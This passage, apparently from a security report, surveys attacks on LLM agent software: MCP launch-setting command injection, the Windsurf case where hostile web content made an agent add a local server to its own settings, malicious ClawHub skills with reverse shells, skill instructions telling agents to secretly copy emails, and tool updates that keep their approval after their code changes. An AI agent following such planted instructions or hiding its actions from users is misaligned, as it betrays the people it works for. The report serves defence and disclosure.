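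Agent Zero, an open-source agent, had a similar flaw in version 0.9.8. Its settings accept a list of outside MCP servers, and the application launched the programs on that list when someone applied the settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30624* (2026) attributes the flaw to a lack of validation or restriction. The entry does not specify who could change the list, but *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, by OX Security, which found both flaws, lists this one among those an attacker could exploit through a web interface.

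Neither application checked that the operator had approved the program, and LangChain-ChatChat also did not check that the person adding it was authorised to do so. INCIBE labels both flaws CWE-77, command injection. The label fits poorly because the field is meant to hold a command, so there is nothing in it to neutralise. As with Langflow, a developer who read only the label might filter input instead of adding the login that the settings page needed.

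Both flaws score 8.6, which is high but not critical, while OX Security rates them critical. According to the breakdown in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33071 · Unknown · Langchain-Chatchat* (2026), the score is lower because it is based on serious harm to availability but only limited harm to confidentiality and integrity. Those limited ratings are hard to reconcile with an attacker who can run any command the service's account can run. With all three set to high, the same formula gives 9.8.

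The security company Positive Technologies listed no fix for the LangChain-ChatChat flaw in a record updated on 3 May, and its record for the Agent-Zero flaw, *PT-2026-33072 · Unknown · Agent-Zero* (2026), listed none on 16 April. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security's summary of its research, advises operators to keep such services off the public internet, run them in a sandbox, and either block outside input to the launch settings or restrict it to commands configured in advance. A proper repair would build the restriction to preconfigured commands into the application, behind an administrator's login.

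### The same setting in other products

OX Security found the pattern in well over a dozen products. They differ mainly in who could write the entry.

| Product | Who could write the entry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain-ChatChat | Anyone who could reach the settings page | No fix known on 3 May |
| Agent Zero | Anyone who could reach the interface, according to OX Security | No fix known on 16 April |
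| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered an account | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Anyone who sent the server an altered request | Patched |
| Upsonic | A user restricted to certain programs | Warning added in version 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf | The author of a web page that the agent processed | Reported, with no patch listed |

Langflow belongs on the list too, because its auto-login setting gave strangers access to the MCP settings as well as the validator.

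Requiring a login would not always have been enough. LiteLLM, which connects applications to many different models, already required one, but permission to use the service should not include permission to run any program on its server. Bisheng also had a login, but anyone could register. DocsGPT's settings form offered only remote servers, but the developers had left the code for launching local ones active, so someone could still request a local server directly, without using the form.

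The developers of Upsonic and Flowise allowed only certain programs to start. OX Security bypassed both allowlists because they included programs that can run other commands when given certain arguments. The network-ai advisory warns of the same danger, which is harder to avoid with MCP because many genuine tool servers start through such general-purpose programs.

### Dangerous default or intended behaviour

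OX Security wanted a change in MCP itself. The company describes the flaws as consequences of one design decision in Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that most developers use to add MCP to a product. The SDK takes a program name and arguments and starts the program. According to flyingpenguin, who quotes the company's longer report, OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and proposed four measures:

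- launching only servers described in a manifest, instead of accepting any command
- blocking high-risk programs by default
- requiring developers to switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode before arguments can vary
- making marketplaces verify who published each server

Anthropic declined, writing in a reply quoted by flyingpenguin that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." LangChain replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input, and the makers of FastMCP, another MCP library, replied that the standard requires starting a program. Anthropic later updated its security document to advise using stdio adapters with caution.

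The argument for OX Security's position is that many separate teams passed outside input to the same function, including some that knew the risk and tried to filter the input. A change in the SDKs would reach all of their products at once, whereas a patch to LiteLLM does not protect other products.

According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, a local server can execute code simply because the client runs it, and the stdio transport is not a sandbox. Reports remain in scope if an attacker can reach the affected SDK code through a remote connection or if the flaw leads to a sandbox escape. In the maintainers' view, a function meant to start programs cannot determine whether the program name it receives came from the machine's owner or a stranger, and only the application has that information.

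Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, makes the argument more forcefully in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). He accepts that the flaws in the individual products are real but points out that programmers' tools have worked this way for years. Jupyter, a program for interactive data analysis, launches whatever command it finds in certain settings files. The version-control program Git runs scripts, called hooks, from a folder inside each project. Nobody treats the hooks folder itself as a vulnerability, but CVE-2024-32002 was one because it let a malicious project write into that folder while someone was copying the project.

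That distinction fits the April flaws well. LangChain-ChatChat let a stranger write to settings that only the operator should control, and its developers could have prevented this without any change to MCP. The SDKs may still need to change, since a library can work as intended and still be easy to misuse.

The four proposed measures would not have helped equally. A list of blocked or permitted programs in the SDK would have had the same weakness that OX Security exploited in Upsonic and Flowise. A dangerous mode would at least make developers notice when they were passing along someone else's input, but a hurried developer could switch it on and forget it. The manifest is the strongest measure for a public service, which could offer its users a few complete server definitions and accept nothing else. It is less useful in a product whose users add their own servers, because someone still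 has to decide who may write the manifest. Marketplace verification addresses a different danger, hostile code inside a server that the user meant to install.

OX Security's headline figures are a poor measure of how many installations were at risk. The company cites more than 150 million downloads. This appears to be a sum across packages, since flyingpenguin's counts for the official Python SDK, LiteLLM and FastMCP total 152 million, and one installation can produce several downloads. OX Security also cites up to 200,000 vulnerable instances and more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but a server can be public without letting strangers edit its launch settings. The company also ran commands on six live production platforms, which is better evidence that the problem existed outside test machines.

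Some makers rejected the reports because their products run the command in a sandbox. OX Security agrees that this protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide the source of other traffic.

### Settings that arrive with a project

A coding agent may read settings from the project folder it works in, so that everyone on a team has the same tools. If those settings include a local MCP server, the project's author has chosen a program to run on the developer's machine. A developer who downloads a stranger's project just to look at it may not expect this.

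Code editors had this problem before agents did. According to Hirschberg, VS Code prompts the developer once to trust a folder, and a later malicious change to the folder's automatic tasks can then run without another prompt. He prefers the method of direnv, a tool that loads settings for each project. It ties approval to a fingerprint of the settings file's contents, so any edit requires new approval. Hirschberg places MCP's protection in Claude Desktop and Cursor, which require approval for each server, in the middle of his ranking. Some other tools require no approval.

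In his account, a person no longer has to edit these settings files. They became acceptable on the assumption that a human would review them before a tool acted on them, but a coding agent can write one in response to an instruction on a web page.

OX Security demonstrated this in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. In CVE-2026-30615, hostile web content led the agent to add a local server to its own settings, and Windsurf then launched the server without asking the user. Unlike the LangChain-ChatChat attack, this one requires the model to act on the hostile content, although the program starts the same way in both. A more resistant model might not have added the server, but blocking the agent from writing to its own launch settings is a defense that would not depend on the model.

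OX Security reported the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but in those products the user had to take at least one action before the settings changed. Their makers did not accept it as a vulnerability. Cursor replied that the behaviour was by design because the user must accept the edit, according to flyingpenguin. Google called it a known issue with no fix planned in the near term. OX Security objects that users may approve an edit without knowing what it contains or does.

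Approval protects users better if they can see the command they are approving. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed requiring any client that offers one-click installation to show the complete command with its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to agree. The proposal is now final, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* contains the same requirement. Both are about one-click installation, so they do not clearly cover an agent's edit to a settings file during a task. Even if they did, someone who accepts dozens of edits an hour is unlikely to study each one. Delimarsky also concedes that users may approve malicious commands anyway and that attackers can make a command look legitimate.

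The broadest test of these products predates the OX Security report. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, four of them VS Code extensions and four with their own editors. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, watched how the agent's settings changed, and studied its code where they could. They assumed an attacker who either controlled files in the project folder or had placed text where the agent or user would retrieve it.

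| Finding | Agents out of 8 |
|---|---|
| At least one route for outside text to inject instructions | 8 |
| Arbitrary command execution with default settings | 5 |
| Theft of data from the user's machine with default settings | 4 |

The attacks in the last two rows needed no approval from the user. Lee and colleagues traced them to 15 security issues, which included both programming errors and policies that let an agent work on files outside the project. One issue was usually not enough for an attack, so they combined several, beginning with hostile text and ending with a command.

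All eight agents read standing instructions from files in the project folder, and seven did so without notifying the user. Two agents kept their saved memory elsewhere on the machine, which protected it from an attacker who controlled the project. Launch settings could be protected the same way, but a team could then no longer easily share them through the project unless each developer approved a copy.

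Five out of eight is a high proportion, but it does not measure flaws in MCP settings alone, because the attacks also used the agents' file and terminal tools. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious project folder is a strong assumption. They withheld the products' names while disclosure was under way, so a developer cannot look up a particular agent. All eight agents have also had more than a year to change.

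### AutoGen Studio and requests from the same machine

Some launch settings come from a request instead of a file. AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft interface for trying out groups of agents, runs as a small web server on the developer's computer. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a development version of AutoGen Studio, which it named AutoJack. A web page could make that version start a program on the developer's computer if an agent running there opened the page.

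The vulnerability combined three mistakes. The server accepted connections to its MCP function only from pages that appeared to come from the same machine, and it treated those pages as trustworthy (CWE-1385, missing origin validation). Its login check skipped the MCP function because the developers expected that function to do its own checking, which it never did (CWE-306), so turning on a login for the rest of the application did not protect the MCP function. The function then launched whatever program the request specified (CWE-78).

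Microsoft attributes the first mistake to a page opened by an agent's browser inheriting the machine's local identity, but doesn't show how this happens. Whether a person or an agent is controlling it, a browser normally reports which website a page came from, so the check should have rejected an ordinary hostile page. Microsoft's demonstration did work from start to finish, with an agent built to summarise web pages.

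The model only had to open the page, which it would do if a user asked for a summary, and a script in the page carried out the rest of the attack. A filter for prompt injection might catch a hidden instruction to visit the page, but Microsoft acknowledges that the filter would not stop the script. GPT Researcher, one of the products in OX Security's advisory, had a related flaw that did not require an agent to do the browsing. If the victim opened a malicious page, that page could run a command through a local copy of the program.

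Few people were exposed. Microsoft stated that the faulty code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release builds there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. A normal installation provided the stable version, 0.4.2.2, which has no MCP function. The flaw affected only developers who chose a pre-release or built the program from source during the affected period. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any attacks.

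In the corrected source code, the server stores the launch settings and issues a single-use identifier for them, so the later connection can no longer specify a program. The MCP function also now requires the normal login. When The Hacker News reported on this in June, PyPI had no build with these changes, and anyone using a pre-release had to install from source. Microsoft also recommends running AutoGen Studio and any agent that browses the web in separate containers or under separate accounts. It advises requiring authentication for sensitive local services even when only the same machine can reach them.

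## Malicious agent skills: reverse shells and other hidden code

Skills are add-on packages that contain a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. An attacker can publish a malicious skill and wait for people to install it, whereas exploiting the MCP flaws required control of a setting that starts programs. In early 2026, researchers found hundreds of skills in one agent's public registry that stole passwords, installed malware or gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

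### The OpenClaw registry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute shell commands, change files and send network requests. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, warned on 2 February that a security failure could affect the user's entire system unless the user sandboxed the agent. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry.

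The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (about 12 per cent) malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent for the audit and checked every finding himself. Antiy's separate analysis, *ClawHavoc*, dates the discovery to 1 February.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. According to Antiy, the attackers registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded disguised skills in bulk. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. Their professional-looking documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and remote login keys.

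Of the other six skills, three offered a fake authentication tool, one posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's configuration file to an outside server, and two opened a reverse shell.

Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills to remove. Secure Blink reports that OpenClaw's creator also added a way for users to report skills. Some malicious skills stayed up for days. In a technical report dated 5 February, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and found that users could still install eight of them. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

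OpenClaw then began scanning the registry, as Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. ClawHub now calculates a fingerprint of each new skill and sends the package to VirusTotal, where a language model summarises what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw calls this "not a silver bullet", because a skill can do harm through ordinary sentences that match no known malware.

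Unit 42 looked at ClawHub again between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with different malware and a new server, more than three months after Koi described the method. A third exploited a limit on what the scanners read. The other two did harm through instructions to the agent. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

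Deleting a skill from the registry does not clean the computers that already have it. According to Unit 42, some of the early skills set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker connected after the user removed the skill. Anyone who installed such a skill therefore has to look for added programs and replace every password and key the agent could reach.

### What a reverse shell shows

Firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. A reverse shell uses an outgoing connection to give the attacker access to a command interpreter on the victim's machine, where the attacker's commands run with the victim's permissions. Koi contrasts this with Atomic macOS Stealer, which collects particular kinds of data. With a reverse shell, an attacker can explore the machine, decide what to take and install more software.

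The two ClawHub skills with reverse shells were presented as tools for searching a prediction market, and their code appeared to do this. But one line in the search function also fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it to open the reverse shell, so anyone who used the skill as intended was compromised. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed this line. Searching the package for a reverse shell would have found nothing, because the script was downloaded only when the search function ran.

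Defenders look for reverse shells because they leave a distinctive trace. A command interpreter normally takes its input from a person at the keyboard or the program that started it. Tying its input and output to an outbound connection to an unfamiliar address rarely has an innocent explanation, so monitoring software can raise an alarm without recognising the particular malware. Detection is harder on a machine that runs an agent, because agents start interpreters and contact websites all day. The useful signs are the direct link between interpreter and connection, and a destination that no task required. Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outbound connections with its documentation.

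A reverse shell hidden in a skill was put there on purpose, and MITRE's catalogue lists this as CWE-506, embedded malicious code. If a reverse shell appears on a running machine, an attacker may have got in through an ordinary flaw, such as the code injection in LangChain's maths chain or the missing login in Langflow. In that case the shell is evidence of a successful attack, and the developer still has to find and fix the flaw that allowed it.

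Security testers use reverse shells legitimately, and a skill made for them might include one openly. A reverse shell is suspicious when it doesn't fit the skill's stated purpose. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found one in a calculator skill and another, which ran every 30 seconds, in a skill for presentations.

### Malicious, careless and harmful by instruction

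Suppose the shop manager installs a skill that converts spreadsheets to PDFs and emails them to her accountant. The skill could endanger her in three ways.

- A careless author has the script paste the file name into a shell command. The skill works until a stranger sends her a spreadsheet with a hostile name. This is operating system command injection (CWE-78), and the author can fix it.
- A malicious author has the script send a copy of every file to a private server. There is no mistake to correct, so she should remove the skill and replace any exposed passwords.
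- Another malicious author includes no script at all. A sentence in SKILL.md tells the agent to copy a second address on every email and not to mention it. The agent does this with its normal email tool, and all the software works as designed.

Only the last of these requires the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Instructions in a skill have an advantage over those on a hostile web page, because the user chose to install the skill and the agent is supposed to follow it.

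Liu, Chen and colleagues found a real skill much like the third example. The two instruction-based skills in Unit 42's report made money for their publishers. One was billed as a financial adviser but had the agent recommend products through the publisher's referral links. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a token that the operator had already bought at the lowest price.

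Many malicious skills combine code with instructions to the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code patterns in all 76 of the skills they confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91 per cent of them. They suggest that the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would reject. In the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, 84 per cent of the problems were in SKILL.md. Some of these problems may involve code, because SKILL.md can contain commands, and the most common problem was downloading and running outside code. A reviewer cannot tell from the file's format whether an attack uses code, and therefore has to read its instructions.

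### Why the published rates differ

In 2026, researchers published estimates of the share of agent skills that were bad, ranging from well under 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They searched for 14 risky patterns with fixed rules and text scanners, then had a language model judge each match. Liu, Chen and colleagues, an overlapping team, searched the same registries in January 2026 for malicious skills only. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and checked whether skills that scanners had flagged still looked suspicious alongside the rest of their software project.

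| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Malicious, careless or merely risky patterns | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical warning | 534 | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | Judged malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
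| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Judged malicious | 824 | Under 8% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill and by hand | 157 | 0.16% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 already flagged | Still suspicious in context | 15 | 0.52% of those flagged |

The 26.1 and 0.16 per cent figures come from the same two registries, one month apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the word "vulnerable" to malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their method could not reliably distinguish them. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most common pattern was a dependency with no fixed version, which is poor practice but rarely an attack. They also reported that 5.2 per cent of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This interpretation seems too strong, because a far larger collection a month later yielded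 only 157 confirmed cases.

To check their labels, Liu, Wang and colleagues had two researchers independently classify 200 skills without seeing the tool's results. The researchers' agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the skills the tool flagged as vulnerable, 87 per cent were also vulnerable by the researchers' final labels, and the tool found 83 per cent of all the skills they labelled vulnerable. These results reasonably support the 26.1 per cent figure as a measure of risky patterns, but they don't show how many of the skills an attacker could exploit.

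Liu, Chen and colleagues required more evidence. They searched the 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its files, system calls and network traffic. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as the fake credentials leaving the container. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case independently and accepted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They report an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.89.

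The registries removed all 157 skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a registry has good reason to remove anything that credible researchers report. The bigger uncertainty is how many malicious skills they missed. Each test stopped after 60 seconds, and when they reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93 per cent contained code that had not been triggered in that time. If even a tenth of all unconfirmed candidates were malicious, the total would be more than three times as high. The 157 is therefore a minimum, as they acknowledge.

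Holzbauer and colleagues' 0.52 per cent is a share of a sample that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It excludes ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub project to compare them with, so it doesn't show how much of the ClawHavoc campaign would have survived such a check. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and considered all of them benign, but 18 is too few to rule out that more than 10 per cent of the flagged projects are malicious. An attacker can also write a project whose documentation matches a hostile skill.

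The share of skills flagged depends almost as much on the scanner as on the definition. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 42 per cent of skills and Cisco's flagged 17 per cent. Only 33 of 27,111 skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh, failed all five scanners that Holzbauer and colleagues compared.

Rates also depend on the date and on a few busy publishers. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, reports more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20 per cent of ClawHub. Koi found a similar number, but they made up less than 8 per cent of the registry, which was growing daily. One publisher uploaded 85 near-identical packages imitating different brands, which made up 54 per cent of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. One person with an upload script can change the rate overnight, so it is a poor measure of how many attackers there are or how many people they reached.

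Collections built for testing detectors can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which pools public datasets, includes one in which 3,944 of 7,944 skills are malicious.

### Tools that change after approval

All of these studies examined skills at one moment, but a skill can change after someone has checked it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that told agents to check the site regularly for new instructions. They had no evidence that Moltbook misused this, but its operator could have changed what every agent with the skill did without publishing a new version of the skill.

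A stranger may also be able to take over a skill. Some marketplaces only link to a project on GitHub, and if the project's owner changes their account name, someone else may be able to register the old one. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed through seven abandoned projects. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names to protect users and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies, as ClawHub already did.

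In November 2026, Kan, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when an approved tool receives a malicious update (*Beyond Prompt Injection*). In all seven agent frameworks they tested (Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose), a tool could keep its permissions after its code changed.

The main test used a tool that tidied text documents. The researchers had a harmless version approved, then replaced it with one that had the same name, description and inputs. The new version still tidied the text but also sent a fake credential to a server, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a research note. Across 2,100 tasks, the hidden action almost always succeeded, and the user received the correct text in all but eight. When the researchers put the attack in the tool's updated description, it worked only if the model read it and made an extra call,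 and it succeeded in about 20 per cent of tasks.

The high success rate is unsurprising, because the model was never shown the hidden action and so could not refuse it. More importantly, the frameworks tied approval to the tool's identity and did not check whether its code had changed. Some asked the user to confirm each call, but the request looked the same as before the update.

Kan and colleagues wrote the tools, triggered the updates and added the pre-installation review themselves, and they did not always use the frameworks' default permissions. The experiment shows that the gap exists in these products, but not how often an ordinary user would be exposed to it or whether criminals have used it.

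Several remedies could close part of the gap.

| Remedy | Skill malicious from the start | Stranger takes over the project | Trusted publisher turns hostile | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | No protection | Blocks the change until the user updates | Blocks the change until the user updates | Delays security fixes |
| Signature | No protection | Blocks the change if the stranger lacks the key | No protection | Publishers must protect their keys |
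| Renewed approval when code changes | Depends on the first review | Depends on the new review | Depends on the new review | Someone must review every update |
| Confinement | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Someone must define what each tool may do |

Pinning means the agent keeps using one exact version of a tool. Pinning has to cover the tool's dependencies too, and it would not help with the Moltbook skill, which got its instructions from a website each time. Kan and colleagues tried a looser rule that accepted any update whose file closely resembled the approved one. The setting that blocked all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of 40 harmless ones.

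A signature shows who published the code and that nobody has altered it since. Signing would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the attackers could have signed their own skills. It also fails against a patient insider. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor.

The most direct answer to this problem is to require approval again whenever a skill changes. The agent stores a fingerprint of the approved code and its dependencies, and refuses to run a changed version until someone has reviewed it. The tool direnv treats project settings the same way. The protection depends on the quality of the review. An automated reviewer rejected 98 per cent of readable malicious updates, but only 7 per cent once the researchers had disguised the code.

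Kan and colleagues therefore recommend combining renewed approval with confinement. A tool that tidies text needs no network connection and no access to other files, so a sandbox without either would have stopped all three attacks. Confinement is less effective if the attack uses a permission the skill needs. The shop manager's PDF skill must send email, so the agent program would also have to check each recipient against addresses she had approved.

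## What vulnerability records show across many projects

Flaws such as those in LangChain and Langflow attract attention because they are severe or have been exploited, so they are a poor guide to which weaknesses are common in software built around language models. In 2026, two groups of researchers studied public vulnerability records more broadly. One group counted the coding mistakes behind the records. The other sorted flaws by whether an attacker needs the model to do something in order to exploit them.

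### Familiar weaknesses in GitHub's advisories

GitHub publishes a database of security advisories for open-source packages. Each advisory gives the affected package, the severity, and usually one or more CWE numbers for the type of mistake in the code. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories about 133 packages.

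The researchers then read each package's documentation to check whether it involved language models. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate them. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general software that often supports language models, such as vector databases. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little connection with language models.

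The table lists the most common weaknesses in the 295 advisories. Its last column covers all 4,101 advisories that GitHub reviewed in 2025 and is calculated from GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.

| Weakness | Advisories out of 295 | Share | Share of all reviewed advisories, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | 7.5% | At most 2.5% |
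| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 | 6.4% | At most 2.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 | 6.4% | 16.4% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 | 6.1% | 5.2% |

In these advisories, weaknesses that let an attacker run code or commands were two to three times as common as in open-source software generally, while cross-site scripting was much rarer. About a fifth of the advisories were rated critical, compared with just under a tenth of all advisories GitHub reviewed.

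Programming languages may explain part of this. More than half of the 295 advisories concern Python packages, compared with 17 per cent of GitHub's total. Packages in PHP, a language used mostly for websites, make up about 3 per cent of the sample but 19 per cent of the total. Cross-site scripting is a flaw in web pages, and Python's pickle format is a common source of unsafe deserialisation, so a sample with more Python and less PHP would tend to have less cross-site scripting and more unsafe deserialisation even if no package used a language model. A comparison with other Python packages would be a fairer test.

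The counts in the table also include the 35 advisories for unrelated packages. Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the other 260 advisories and found that the same weaknesses were the most common. CWE-77 appeared 11 times, CWE-78 and CWE-502 nine times each, and CWE-94 eight times. They concluded that language models had introduced no new class of weakness in the code itself.

The label counts alone are weak support for that conclusion. Advisory writers choose labels from MITRE's existing catalogue, so counting the labels could hardly reveal a type of mistake that the catalogue lacks. But the researchers also read the 100 sampled advisories by hand, and the conclusion fits the individual cases, in which the faulty code passed untrusted text to an interpreter, a shell or a loader.

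### Risk labels for the same advisories

A CWE number identifies the defect but not how an attacker reaches it, so two of the researchers also labelled the 100 advisories with the security foundation OWASP's ten risk categories for language model applications.

Supply chain risk was the most common label, appearing on 44 advisories. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it needs, appeared on 20, and prompt injection on 18. Disclosure of sensitive information and uncontrolled consumption of resources appeared on 17 each, and unsafe handling of the model's output on 12.

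The supply chain figure is hard to interpret because GitHub's database covers packages that other developers build on, so a labeller could reasonably apply the category to almost any flaw in it. The most common weakness under this label was ordinary operating system command injection. The figure doesn't mean that someone had tampered with 44 packages.

The combinations of labels are more informative. Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label, and seven combined prompt injection, unsafe output handling and excessive agency. Those three labels describe an attack path in which an attacker's text influences the model, the application accepts the model's output without checking it, and a tool has enough power to do harm with that output. A CWE number for command injection covers only the last part of this path.

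The two labellers worked independently before settling their differences. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, both of which correct for chance. The figures differ because most labels are absent from most advisories, so the labellers often agreed that a label did not apply, and this kind of agreement raises kappa less than AC1. Kappa is therefore the better guide to how consistently they applied the rarer labels, and 0.76 is still a respectable score.

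### Flaws that need the model to act

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, started from a list of 230 open-source components on Huntr, a platform that pays people who find flaws in AI software. They searched three vulnerability databases for these components and found 2,888 vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. They kept 116 that they could set up and test, and divided them into two groups.

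- An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is one whose exploitation requires an action by the language model. There were 41 of these.
- An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is one in model-related software that needs no such action. There were 75 of these.

A flaw in a LangChain component that queries the graph database Neo4j belongs to the LLM-in-the-loop group (CVE-2024-8309). An attacker can ask a question that leads the model to write a malicious query. The component runs that query, which can give the attacker control of the database. The flaw in Hugging Face's model loader, which an attacker can exploit with only a malicious file, belongs to the LLM-ecosystem group.

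Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws by what the application does with the model's output:

- runs it as program code (20 flaws)
- runs it as a database query (7)
- uses it to choose a tool or a tool's arguments (7)
- displays it to a user, for example as a web page (4)
- parses it and passes the result to another part of the program (3)

Of the 41 flaws in the group, 27 (65.9 per cent) were injection and execution weaknesses, and 21 (51.2 per cent) were rated critical.

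It is unclear how much more severe these flaws are than others. The paper's abstract gives gaps of 15.5 and 30.3 per cent from its two comparison groups, but the body gives 28.8 and 35.1 per cent. Readers can't tell which pair is right without the underlying counts, so the 51.2 per cent figure is safer to quote. Even that figure partly reflects how CVSS works, because nearly half of the 41 flaws let the model's output run as code, and CVSS scores code execution very high whether or not the attack depends on what the model outputs.

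The 116 vulnerabilities had to be reproducible, which excluded any with a vague description or an unavailable version. The 41 that need the model therefore don't show that a third of all vulnerabilities in AI software do. An earlier version of the paper used a wider definition, which also covered attacks that begin at the model's interface or damage the model itself. By that definition, Ma and colleagues counted 205 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, or 7 per cent. They reported spending 240 hours on the sorting, or about five minutes per record, which is little time to work out how an attack travels through an unfamiliar program.

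### The same defects in a different mix

Shifat and colleagues found the usual coding mistakes, whereas Ma and colleagues found that the mistakes are distributed differently when the model takes part. Both can be true, because familiar flaws can occur in unusual proportions. Each of Ma and colleagues' subtypes has a familiar counterpart. Running the model's output as code is code injection, running it as a query is usually SQL injection or a close relative, and displaying it without sanitizing it is cross-site scripting.

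Much of the concentration also follows from the definition. A vulnerability counts as LLM-in-the-loop only if the model's action leads to the harm, which usually means that its output reaches somewhere dangerous. This excludes most weaknesses like Langflow's missing login, so injection flaws make up a larger share of what remains. Developers can still use the distribution to decide where to look first in an application that passes model output to other components, but it is not evidence that models cause programmers to make different mistakes.

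The samples also differ. Shifat and colleagues took 13 months of advisories from one database, including denial-of-service flaws and weaknesses in supporting software. Ma and colleagues chose components that a bounty platform covers, drew on three databases and then required a working test. The percentages from one study therefore can't be used to confirm or refute those from the other.

### Why these flaws were harder to repair

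Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools could fix the 116 flaws. They ran each of five repair tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5), for a total of 20 configurations. AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python, so those two tools attempted only 35 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 50 of the 75 others.

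A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, blocked every attack in the security tests and passed all the tests of its normal functions. The security tests started from malicious output that a model could have produced, so they measured whether the patch made the surrounding code safe, not how easily an attacker could get a live model to produce such output.

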